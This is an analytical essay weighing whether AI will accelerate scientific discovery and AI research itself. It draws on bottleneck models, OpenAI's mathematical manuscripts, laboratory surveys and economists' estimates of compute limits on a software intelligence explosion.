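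The model assumes a fixed list of tasks, but in real research new tools often create new work. In a published comment on the paper, the economist Bronwyn Hall notes that computers transformed important parts of particle physics, while people still carry out a large share of the important research tasks. New work for people would limit how much AI speeds up research. But discoveries can also remove tasks. If a test on cultured cells replaced an experiment on live mice, researchers would no longer need anyone to breed the mice, feed them or wait for them to grow old. This would speed up research as much as having a perfect machine do all of that work, and Amodei expects intelligence to produce this kind of change in the long run.

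The most important assumption for this dispute is that λ and the automation share are independent. Jones varies one while holding the other fixed, so he can describe a strange kind of AI that is infinitely good at its present tasks and useless for any others. In a footnote, he suggests a more natural version, in which machines have some level of ability at every task and laboratories use them wherever they are cheaper than people. As machines improve, they become cheaper than people at more tasks, so the automation share rises without a separate assumption.

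Jones doesn't work this version out, but his formula shows how much difference it could make if AI takes over more tasks as it improves. Suppose AI gets ten times better three times in a row, making it 1,000 times better overall. If it takes over no new tasks, progress goes 2.2 times faster. If each tenfold improvement also lets AI take over a tenth of the tasks people still do, progress goes 4 times faster, and if each lets it take over half of them, 94 times faster. The last figure is somewhat too high, because AI would at first be only slightly cheaper than people at the tasks it had just taken over.

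So sceptics and proponents can use the same model, with the same θ, and reach estimates that differ by a factor of forty if they disagree about how many human tasks become possible for a machine when it gets smarter. Reading papers, writing code and planning experiments probably become possible. Handling tissue samples depends more on robots than on intelligence, although a smarter system might design a better robot. Signing consent forms and approving drugs will remain human tasks for as long as the law requires it.

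### Choosing numbers for a particular field

The answer will differ a lot between fields, and Jones thinks researchers should estimate it for each of them. The engineer Karthik Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, suggests a rough way to start. He sorts whatever slows a field down into five kinds:

- deep intelligence, such as insight, theory and new ideas
- routine work that someone could program, such as cleaning data or running standard tests
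- experiments and data
- infrastructure and capital, from wet laboratories to factories
- verification, which includes peer review, safety certification and regulation

He expects AI to speed up mainly the first two, along with parts of experiments and verification. He then adds up the shares that AI could speed up and applies Amdahl's law. For pure mathematics he guesses that 90% of the bottleneck is intelligence and routine work, which allows a tenfold speed-up. For commercial aviation he guesses 30%, which allows a speed-up of only about 1.4 times even with perfect AI. Engineers would still have to build prototypes and test them for thousands of hours, regulators would have to approve them, and airlines would have to replace fleets worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

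Duraisamy's shares are guesses, and he says that the five kinds aren't really independent, but they help show how Jones's model differs from Amdahl's law. If f is the share of present spending that goes on tasks which AI comes to do infinitely well, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to 1/(1 − f), and Jones's formula with θ = −1 gives the square of that. The 90% for mathematics therefore allows a speed-up of 100 times instead of 10, and the 30% for aviation allows 2 times instead of 1.4. The limits differ because Jones assumes that a laboratory can move the money it saves to the remaining tasks. That makes sense for mathematics, where the remaining task might be choosing good problems and a department could put all of its people on it. For an aircraft maker waiting for a regulator, more money helps much less, and Amdahl's law is probably more accurate.

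Both calculations are extremely sensitive to f when f is large. If the true share in mathematics were 95% instead of 90%, Duraisamy's limit would rise from 10 to 20, and Jones's from 100 to 400. Nobody can estimate such a share to within five percentage points by thinking about it, so a precise forecast for a field like mathematics means little. In aviation the same error hardly matters, since moving from 30% to 35% raises the limit only from 1.4 to 1.5. The sceptics' low estimates for slow, physical fields are therefore more reliable than anyone's high estimates for fast, mental ones, as long as the shares don't change. Duraisamy admits that they might, and that AI could cross some threshold after which the whole breakdown would be different.

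Jones would replace the guesses with tests. He gives the example of PaperBench, a test in which AI systems try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers. Its designers divided the work into 8,316 separately graded tasks and compared the systems with people. The best system managed 21% of the tasks in 2025. To measure the automation share, Jones proposes counting the tasks that AI does reliably and more cheaply than people. To measure θ, he would vary how well each task is done and see how the overall result changes. Machine learning is an easy field to start with because nearly all of its tasks happen on a computer. To do the same for a chemistry laboratory, someone would have to list the jobs people do by hand, such as clearing jammed racks and wiping up spilled powder at the A-Lab.

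## What AI systems have sped up in mathematics and in the laboratory

Mathematicians don't need laboratory equipment, and a computer can check many of their proofs. So if the bottleneck argument is right, present AI systems should speed up mathematics a great deal and laboratory science much less. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares how long it takes to find out that an idea is wrong. A program that checks proofs gives a result within seconds. In materials research, calculating whether a compound is stable takes hours and gives only a rough guide. Trying to make the compound can take months, and someone still has to interpret the result.

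Many proponents, including Amodei, also expect AI to speed up mathematics more than laboratory work in the early years, so finding that gap would not prove them wrong. Other results would weaken the sceptics' case. If AI had done little for either field, the likely reason would be weak AI rather than slow experiments. If it had sped up laboratories as much as mathematics, slow experiments would matter less than Kelly thought.

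### OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had written about open problems in mathematics. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium chatbot. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate very roughly that this much computing costs $100 to $1,000.

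Many of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The table's two percentages for this share differ so much because Leech and colleagues calculate it by problem, while Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) gives it by manuscript.

| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Problems OpenAI gave the model | about 4,000 | |
| Problems with a published result | 372 | 9% of the 4,000 |
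| Problems OpenAI claims to have fully solved | about 234 | 63% of the 372 |
| Problems with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 42% of the 372 |
| Manuscripts with a Lean proof | 162 | 22% of the 722 |

The 9% is hard to interpret. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* explains that OpenAI published only the results it judged significant, so the model may have solved more. An earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45%. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wants the company to publish the failures too, which would help people estimate how much of mathematics such a model can automate.

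The best-checked of the major claims is about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, states that all the zeros that matter have a real part of exactly 1/2. Mathematicians knew that these real parts lie between 0 and 1, but could not rule out a strip of any fixed width at either edge. A 199-page manuscript claims that no real part is above 7/8 and, by symmetry, that none is below 1/8. The proof is complete in Lean, and someone outside the company has replicated the check. Leech and colleagues point out that the formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard definition of the zeta function, so the proof is unlikely to be of a different statement.

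The mathematician Frank Calegari wrote that nobody had imagined anyone proving this without proving the whole hypothesis. But according to the manuscript, its main contribution was to make two existing methods work together. OpenAI did not use its standard procedure for this result, so it probably took far more than three hours of computing. Still, mathematicians appear to have had the data and instruments they needed, which is good evidence that thinking was the scarce input in mathematics.

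### Checking the proofs

A Lean proof guarantees only the statement as written in Lean, so a person still has to confirm that it matches the original problem. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet done so. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) examined 38 of the 372 groups of results and labelled 19 as having a formal proof of the main result. Those labels are based on the files and descriptions in OpenAI's repository rather than on rerunning every proof.

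OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and that the other two depended on it. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI also revised 14 more and told reporters that its own audit had found the problems.

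Errors can spread in the same way through other parts of the release. One manuscript claims that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Its proof relies on two other new results in the release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote.

Outside mathematicians have been cautious. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory, and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). He expects acceptance to take time. Sutherland thinks most of the results will prove right or fixable, but that some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) adds that Roland Bauerschmidt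 of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he read cited other people's work better. A colleague of Monash University's Melissa Lee could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

Some of the checking is also becoming automatic. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, a tool that uses language models to referee papers. It found a mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. OpenAI's internal review had missed these mistakes, and experts confirmed them, but the main conclusions survived revision. OSVerify also found an error in an early proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem that had been open for more than 55 years, after twelve rounds of checking by leading AI models had found nothing wrong. These results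 come from the tool's makers, and they can't show how many errors it misses. But if all eleven preprints contained mistakes, it would be unwise to trust every line of the unchecked manuscripts.

Checking has therefore become the slow step in mathematics too. If a specialist needed two weeks for each of the 560 manuscripts without a Lean proof, one person would take more than 21 years to read them. The mathematicians Infobae cites expect that understanding everything could take months or years. But mathematicians can share out this work, and an AI that wrote more of the proofs in Lean could do much of the checking itself, though mathematicians would still need to understand the results themselves to build on them. In an experiment on ageing, neither more people nor AI can shorten the wait for a mouse to grow old.

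### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could develop a singularity, a point where some quantity becomes infinite and the equations stop describing the flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for the answer since 2000.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can develop a singularity when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), about ten thousand copies of an internal model worked on the problem together for 88 hours, and writing and checking the proof in Lean took another 17. An outside estimate puts the computing cost near a million dollars. According to *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026), the claim corresponds to the two statements in the Clay Institute's four-statement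 formulation that allow an outside force. Most people who talk about the problem mean the versions without one, and OpenAI has said it will not claim the prize.

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) argues that the Lean code doesn't match the written proof. At one lemma, an intermediate step, the code proves a weaker statement than the written proof does, so it can't certify that proof. If the final statement in Lean is the right one and the computer accepts every step leading to it, the theorem is still true even if the written argument has a gap. But mathematicians read proofs to learn why something is true, and the written version may mislead them. News outlets also disagree on the proof's status. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* calls it a proposed solution, while Hindustan Times' *AI companies want to become frontier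 scientific researchers* treats the problem as solved.

It is also unclear how much time the swarm saved. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked on related questions for about a year with AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. By mid-August they had found singularities in two similar systems of equations, and they posted those proofs the day before OpenAI's announcement. They also had a result for Navier–Stokes with weakened viscosity, which they held back until they could verify it. They accused OpenAI of gaining access to their data and using their ideas, which the company denied. Even if OpenAI worked independently, Buckmaster and Alpöge were already close, so the swarm may have brought the theorem forward by months or a few years rather than decades. Since they also relied on AI, the case still counts as a speed-up for mathematics.

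### What laboratory scientists report

*AI in Science: Early Insights*, released by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech in September 2026, is the closest thing to an overview of AI's effect on the rest of science. It combines 15 million conversations with Google's chatbot Gemini, an inventory of 2,690 specialised models, and a survey of 637 researchers in Britain and the United States. The respondents said AI saves them about seven hours a week. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 44% said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years towards later stages such as experiments and data collection. And 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

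Even at face value, saving seven hours in a 45-hour week is a modest gain, letting a scientist do the same work about 1.2 times as fast. Nearly half of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it checking what the AI produced. If the seven hours don't already exclude that checking, the speed-up falls to about 1.1 times. These figures cover only working hours, not the time experiments take.

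The survey has several weaknesses. The researchers recruited scientists through online panels, which may over-represent frequent users of AI, and more than three-quarters of the sample used it frequently or intensively. People are also poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. In a 2025 randomised trial by the research organisation METR, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Scientists also had more ideas than they could test long before AI, and the survey had no comparison group to show whether their backlog would have grown without it.

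Google also has an interest in the results, since it sells Gemini and built some of the best-known specialised models. Even the finding that experiments are backed up suits a company whose systems produce ideas, because it places the problem in testing rather than in the ideas. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), published two months before the survey, had already identified validation as the new bottleneck.

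A growing backlog could mean that laboratories can't keep up with good hypotheses, or that AI produces many that aren't worth testing. Mihai Codreanu, the Google economist who co-led the study, told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that his team did not measure the hypotheses' quality, though he suspects that most are plausible. Suppose a laboratory can test ten ideas a year and one in ten works. A hundred more ideas of the same quality would bring no extra successes, because the laboratory could still test only ten. If AI could choose the ten so that three worked, the laboratory would make discoveries three times as fast with the same number of experiments. It is therefore more useful to ask whether AI helps scientists choose which ideas to test than to count the ideas it produces. Codreanu hopes it will help them choose better.

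Some laboratories have automated the experiments themselves, with mixed results at Ginkgo and the A-Lab. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automation is still mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helps people who have never done laboratory biology. The 153 participants attempted a series of tasks in a real laboratory, some using AI models and the internet and the rest only the internet. Four people (5.2%) in the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the other group. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five separate tasks, but each of those differences could have been due to chance.

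The trial rules out a dramatic effect, but AI could still have had a smaller, useful one. By the sample-size formula for clinical trials, researchers would need more than 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that AI had doubled a 6.6% success rate. The trial is also weak evidence about experts, because novices fail for lack of hands-on skill, while experts already have that skill and may instead be short of ideas or time to read. The models dated from mid-2025, so later ones might do better.

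### An enzyme and a cancer protein

In September 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had used Claude to discover an enzyme system that might succeed CRISPR as a gene-editing tool. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen had been studying the same system for four years, and that the group says it had shared its findings with Claude.

How much Claude sped up the discovery depends on what it had to start from. If it recognised the system from published data, the case resembles Swanson's work on fish oil, where everything needed had already been published. If it built on the group's unpublished results, those four years of laboratory work count towards the time the discovery took, and most of the apparent speed-up disappears. Both could be partly true. Either way, finding an enzyme is only the first step in making a tool from it. Regulators first approved a CRISPR treatment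 in late 2023, 11 years after the editing tool appeared.

In a September 2026 *Nature* feature, the journalist Elie Dolgin described how Anna Pertl, a doctoral student at the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts, used Google's Co-Scientist, a system that generates and ranks hypotheses. She asked it about MYC, a protein that runs out of control in most cancers and that drug developers have struggled to target for decades. According to Infobae's retelling, she submitted the question one evening in July, and by morning the system had read more than 700 papers, proposed 108 strategies and rejected 107 of them.

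The remaining idea was the opposite of what her laboratory had been thinking. Clusters of proteins gather at the MYC gene and switch it on, and researchers had looked for drugs to dissolve the clusters. Co-Scientist's strategy was to glue them together until the cell could no longer read the DNA. Her colleague Kalon Overholt said they had never thought of anything like it. The system also greatly shortened the reading, since a person would need about nine working weeks to read 700 papers at half an hour each.

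Before the run, Pertl and Overholt spent nearly an hour correcting the system. It had taken the clusters for the drug instead of the target, and assumed that they always switch genes on, though some switch them off. Without those corrections, all 108 strategies would have addressed a problem that doesn't exist. An hour is short compared with nine weeks of reading, but only someone who already knew the biology could have made the corrections.

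Some weeks later Pertl ran the same request again with the deadlines and budget of a doctorate added, and the system found no viable hypothesis. Sceptics can reasonably take this as a small example of the bottleneck argument, since the system had proposed its idea only when the request left out limits on time and money. But one rerun is weak evidence, because the same system can give different answers to the same request. Being told that nothing is viable within those limits may also be useful, if it stops a student from spending four years on an experiment she can't finish.

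### Whether AI will speed up science or slow it

In an October 2026 essay on Noahpinion, Noah Smith argues that a golden age of discovery is likely. Besides the gain from copying he had described earlier, he expects AI to remove what he calls the theory bottleneck, or at least to make the step from data to theory ten times shorter. He also expects it to almost eliminate the effort of reading the literature. In his best example, OpenAI split the analysis of a dataset among thousands of AI agents. The dataset covered how disabling genes affects cells in the mouse brain. OpenAI estimated that people doing the same analysis one gene at a time would need months to a year. The agents reproduced earlier findings and found new leads.

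OpenAI said the results help prioritise further experiments, which is where the scientists in the Google survey say they are stuck. Smith's historical examples also suggest that removing the theory step would save less time than he implies. He writes that James Watson and Francis Crick needed about a year to work out the shape of DNA once the data existed. But William Astbury and Florence Bell had published X-ray pictures of DNA in 1938, so working out the shape instantly would have saved about one year out of fifteen. Better judgement might have saved more, since few biologists thought DNA was important for much of that time. Smith accepts that some essential task may still need human researchers, but he would bet against this lasting much longer.

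Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Could AI slow science?*, argue that AI might slow scientific progress. The number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while by most measures progress stayed level or slowed. They compare using AI to produce more papers with adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth. Scientists can read only so much, so when too many papers appear, they turn to work that is already famous and overlook new ideas.

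They also expect more errors. Even before chatbots, mistakes in the use of machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields, and a review of over 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI found no clinically useful tool. They worry too that AI models predict well without explaining anything, which could keep bad theories in use. Their example is the astronomers who kept adding small circles to the planets' orbits to save the theory that everything goes round the Earth.

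That example is less clear-cut than they suggest. They write that the two systems predicted about equally well and that the Sun-centred one won because it was simpler. But in 1610 Galileo's telescope showed that Venus has a full set of phases, which the old system could not produce, and Johannes Kepler's tables of 1627 were far more accurate than earlier ones. So the Sun-centred system won in large part because of a new instrument and better predictions, though Kepler's theory certainly mattered.

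There is some evidence of the loss of variety they fear. Bisht and colleagues cite a study of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics shrank by 4.6%. That drop is small, and scientists who adopt AI may already have been more productive. About half of respondents in Google's survey said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work. Bisht and colleagues also asked twelve leading models from four providers for hypotheses in two sciences, and the answers were very similar. If that holds more widely, a million copies of an AI would explore far fewer ideas than a million scientists.

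OpenAI's release partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, since 722 manuscripts arrived at once, more than qualified readers could keep up with. But mathematics has a remedy that most sciences lack, because a computer can check whether a proof written in Lean is complete, however many other papers appear. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI could help catch errors in other fields if journals and funders reward people for finding them.

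### Other explanations for the gap

AI has so far done more for mathematics than for laboratory science, as the bottleneck argument predicts, but slow experiments are not the only possible reason.

An alternative explanation is that AI systems are better at mathematics because developers can easily train them on it. Companies train their models by rewarding success on tasks with checkable answers, and mathematics supplies an almost unlimited number of these. The Hindustan Times article mentions speculation that OpenAI's manuscripts were a by-product of such training. If this explanation is right, biology lags partly because the models are worse at it, and a stronger system might learn much more from the same number of experiments, as proponents expect.

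Another explanation, from Bisht and colleagues, is that published papers leave out what laboratories learn from failure. They cite a 2016 study in which a model trained on unpublished failed experiments chose better conditions for making new compounds than experienced chemists did. Laboratories could partly fix this by recording their failures, without faster experiments or smarter machines. But nobody can record everything a laboratory learns, as Collins found when laboratories tried to copy the TEA laser from published descriptions.

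It may also be too early to see the gains. Mathematicians can count a proof on the day it appears, but a drug that began with an idea from AI in 2026 would probably not reach patients until well into the 2030s. Small gains so far are therefore consistent with either small or large eventual gains.

A record of how often AI's ideas succeed when tested would help separate these explanations. Zitnik and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, describe a way of working that would produce one. Scientists would choose the experiments, and an AI would review its hypotheses as results came in and record which hypothesis lay behind each result. At present, they write, the loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is often anecdotal, and the feedback is sparse, late and noisy.

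If the share of successful ideas rose with each new model, intelligence would be replacing experiments, and the proponents would be right to expect laboratory science to catch up. If that share stayed flat while the models improved and the backlogs grew, the sceptics would have much better evidence than a survey can provide.

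## Whether the argument applies to AI research itself

An intelligence explosion could start even if laboratory science stayed slow for years. Good's loop requires machines that speed up the design of machines, and most of that work consists of writing programs, running them and looking at the results, with no need to wait for lab animals to age. The sceptics' best examples come from medicine and particle physics, so they are weak evidence about AI research.

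But experiments also slow AI research. Researchers can rarely tell by reasoning alone whether a new training method will work, so they train a model with it and measure the result. Small tests take minutes, the largest training runs take months, and all of them need expensive chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research in 2024 went to the final training of its models. Most of the rest went to experiments.

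### Faster researchers with the same computers

Chollet wrote in 2017 that human brains were "never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. Taken literally, this implies that faster researchers would make almost no difference. In reply to this claim, Yudkowsky guessed that researchers who thought 1,000 times faster would make AI progress 50 times faster. He expected the next version of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, to arrive much sooner. That is convincing for TensorFlow, since writing software is mostly thinking and quick tests, but less so for a new training method whose benefits appear only in a large run.

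Company spending gives a rough check on both views. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a large model. If a company spends sensibly and a third of its budget goes to researchers, 1% more research labour should speed up its progress by about a third of 1%. Extending that rule to a thousandfold increase in research labour gives a speed-up of 1,000^(1/3), or ten times, which is far more than Chollet's claim allows and far less than Yudkowsky's guess. But the rule holds only for small changes, so it can't be relied on for an increase this large.

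### The economists' version

The economists' version takes the kind of average in Jones's model and applies it to two inputs. Let L be the thinking that goes into AI research and K the computing power, both measured as multiples of today's amounts. If the two matter equally at the start, the pace of progress is

pace = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ, the Greek letter rho, does the same job as Jones's θ. If ρ is negative and K stays at 1, the pace can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ), however large L becomes.

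Tom Davidson examines this version of the bottleneck argument in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). With ρ at −0.2, unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up AI software progress about 30 times. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, is more sceptical. It cited an estimate for American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, which limits the speed-up to about 6 times. Epoch argued that bottlenecks that strong would stop a software-only explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. The table applies the formula to both values, and to ρ = 0, where there is no ceiling.

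| Thinking applied to AI research | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 3.2 times faster | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 100,000 times | 316 | 20 | 5.5 |
| Unlimited | no limit | 32 | 5.7 |

Davidson thinks that ρ for AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. Economists' estimates for other industries mostly fall below that range, but he discounts them for several reasons. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by perhaps a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change that ratio by many powers of ten. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would go six times faster if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee.

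His best objection is that researchers need experiments, and computing power is only a means of running them. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. So the input the formula holds fixed would grow along with the thinking.

A sceptic can answer that only experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs are very informative. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments has probably fallen over the past decade, because the largest runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet progress did not slow. But the research workforce grew enormously in the same years, which could have hidden the effect of running fewer large experiments. Cunningham and colleagues also cite some evidence for the sceptic, a finding that algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If the best new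 ideas help mainly at large scale, small tests will miss many of them, much as tests on roundworms overstated what the same genes would do for mice.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised a different problem in a comment on Davidson's post. Computing power for AI experiments has grown about a hundred-million-fold in 13 years, while research labour has grown perhaps a thousand- to ten-thousand-fold. If the two were strong complements, labour should have become a hard limit by now, and companies should have lost interest in buying more chips. Another commenter answered that chips also became far cheaper, so companies would have bought more of them anyway. Davidson found Greenblatt's point persuasive against the simple formula but less so against a version that counts only large experiments, because the number of large experiments has changed much less.

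Greenblatt also imagines a rival to OpenAI whose staff think ten times more slowly and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median employee. Such a company would surely be much slower, perhaps by a factor of ten. It would be a strange coincidence if extra speed and skill stopped helping at exactly the level of OpenAI's current staff. This is a good reason to doubt very low ceilings, though it doesn't show whether the ceiling is 30 or 300.

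Nobody has measured ρ well. Epoch said it knew of no good estimate for AI research, and a later attempt to infer it from companies' spending was inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of labour and computing power or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would go with twice as much of each.

Davidson estimates a 10–40% chance of a software intelligence explosion despite limits on computing power. He defines one as software gains within a year, on existing hardware, equivalent to at least 100,000 times more training compute. If software efficiency now triples every year, that is more than ten years' progress in one. Epoch's value of ρ would rule this out, because it would limit progress to at most six times today's pace.

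### How strong the feedback is now

Davidson's formula gives the speed-up from a given amount of thinking. An intelligence explosion also requires each improvement in AI to add enough thinking to produce the next. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close AI research is to meeting this condition, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. They measure AI ability with Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.

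By their figures, doubling the efficiency of AI software adds about 4.5 points to the index. Because ideas get harder to find, research effort also has to double to keep efficiency growing at the same rate. The loop sustains itself only if a gain of 4.5 points roughly doubles research effort, an increase of about 15% a point. They estimate that the actual increase has been about 9% a point, based on a reported productivity gain that they think is too high. Between early 2025 and mid-2026, Anthropic's models gained 16 points, and its engineers went from no clear benefit to reporting that Claude made them four times as productive. At 9%, doubling efficiency would raise research effort by only about half, and progress would slow unless companies kept adding people and chips.

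The gap between 9% and 15% offers limited reassurance, because the 15% threshold depends on how fast software has been improving. The authors assume that efficiency triples each year, but they also list an estimate of tenfold. If that estimate is right and everything else is unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, and AI research would already be past it. The 9% is also an average, and if the whole fourfold gain had come in the last nine points, each would have been worth about 15%. On the other hand, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort has grown faster than the authors assume, each unit of effort achieves less, and the threshold is higher.

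Two of the authors stress in a note for METR (2026) that the greatest uncertainty is how much a more capable model speeds up the search for better algorithms. They consider several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, find no overwhelming evidence for any of them, and conclude that they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

Companies have begun to publish measurements, but most track how much researchers use AI, not how much it speeds up their work. Anthropic's index of research automation, explained in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, grades work from 0 (no AI involved) to 5 (AI works alone). At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, and did none of it fully autonomously.

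To build the index, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology report. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude graded them. Claude may be biased when grading its maker's use of it, though the rise since February is probably too large to be an artefact. Even if the 26% is accurate, it does not imply a large speed-up. If that share of the work became instantaneous and the rest took as long as before, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of 1.35 times.

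Anthropic also said in September 2026 that it had found no sustained twofold speed-up attributable to AI. One likely reason is that other steps now limit the pace of the work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the constraint at Anthropic. Staff surveys give much higher estimates, such as the fourfold gain, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* warns that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such questions.

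At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 by late August, according to a company chart reproduced by Willison (2026). He guesses that the steep rise in late July came when staff got access to a stronger model. The chart doesn't measure what the researchers got for the money, though a company wouldn't normally pay that much without some benefit.

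METR tested this more directly with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People have made the training 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements. METR estimated that each 1% gain took them about 16 hours of work, most of it on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to work on the problem. They made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. They started from a version that people had already optimised heavily, so the easy gains were gone. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to a robot helping to pick apples, and notes the common complaint that agents take only the low-hanging ones.

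### Whether AI can practise inside a data centre

If the loop did take off, it would produce an AI that is extremely good at AI research. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) disputes many proponents' assumption that such a system would soon be good at everything else. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

Reed argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most things. Programming is an exception because the internet contains the code itself, whereas it mostly contains descriptions of and advice about work such as running a company or negotiating a treaty. He thinks AI would have progressed painfully slowly at coding if the internet had never existed, and that it is in that position now for most other jobs.

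Reed thinks simulation would not help much, because a system cut off from the world cannot tell whether it is really improving. He mentions a test of AI programmers in which the software's maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted. Some information, such as which products customers will buy, doesn't exist until people act. So he expects general superintelligence to need wide and laborious use of AI in the economy. He credits Dwarkesh Patel with a similar idea, a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion".

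The usual reply is that a better learner needs less practice. Reed answers that no amount of efficiency helps if the relevant data don't exist. He also asks how automated researchers would recognise a better learning method without a wide range of real problems to try it on. They could partly get round this by withholding a whole subject, such as chemistry, from a system and measuring how quickly it learns it, but only for subjects that people have already recorded well.

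Davidson makes a stronger version of the reply in the discussion under his post. Copies of an AI can pool what they learn. If it takes 1,000 experiments to move a field forward one step, a human expert might see ten of them, while the AI would see all 1,000. He thinks AI systems could gather more experience in under a year than an expert gets in a lifetime. Another participant objects that a researcher's sense of which questions are worth asking goes out of date as a field moves, so the AI would need to keep seeing new experiments. Davidson accepts that this would be a bottleneck but doesn't expect a long delay. The disagreement is then about how long the 1,000 experiments take, which varies by field for the same reasons as before.

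Reed's case is strongest against a system sealed inside a data centre, but AI companies already sell their models to millions of people. This use produces some of the practice data he says they lack. He thinks the companies might even take over whole industries one at a time to get it, which would be slower than an intelligence explosion inside a laboratory but could still be fast.

Cunningham and colleagues model the same possibility mathematically by separating a narrow ability to improve algorithms, which feeds back into AI research, from the broad abilities that the economy needs, which do not. In their model, the narrow ability can accelerate without the broad abilities keeping up. They think that in the near term, acceleration is more likely to be confined to work that is easy to check, such as software and mathematics. It could still spread to other work, for example if the narrow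 system invented a much more efficient way of learning.

### From better software to robots and factories

Proponents of an intelligence explosion expect a sufficiently capable AI to remove physical limits too. Yudkowsky wrote in MIRI's reply to Chollet that an agent able to design proteins to order could build its own biology and molecular machinery, and would then hardly depend on the rest of the economy. He added that people have always worked around bottlenecks, since otherwise the economy would have run out of wheat in 1200. But people took centuries to work around the limits on wheat, and an AI would have to work around its own bottlenecks in months or years for the explosion to continue without a pause.

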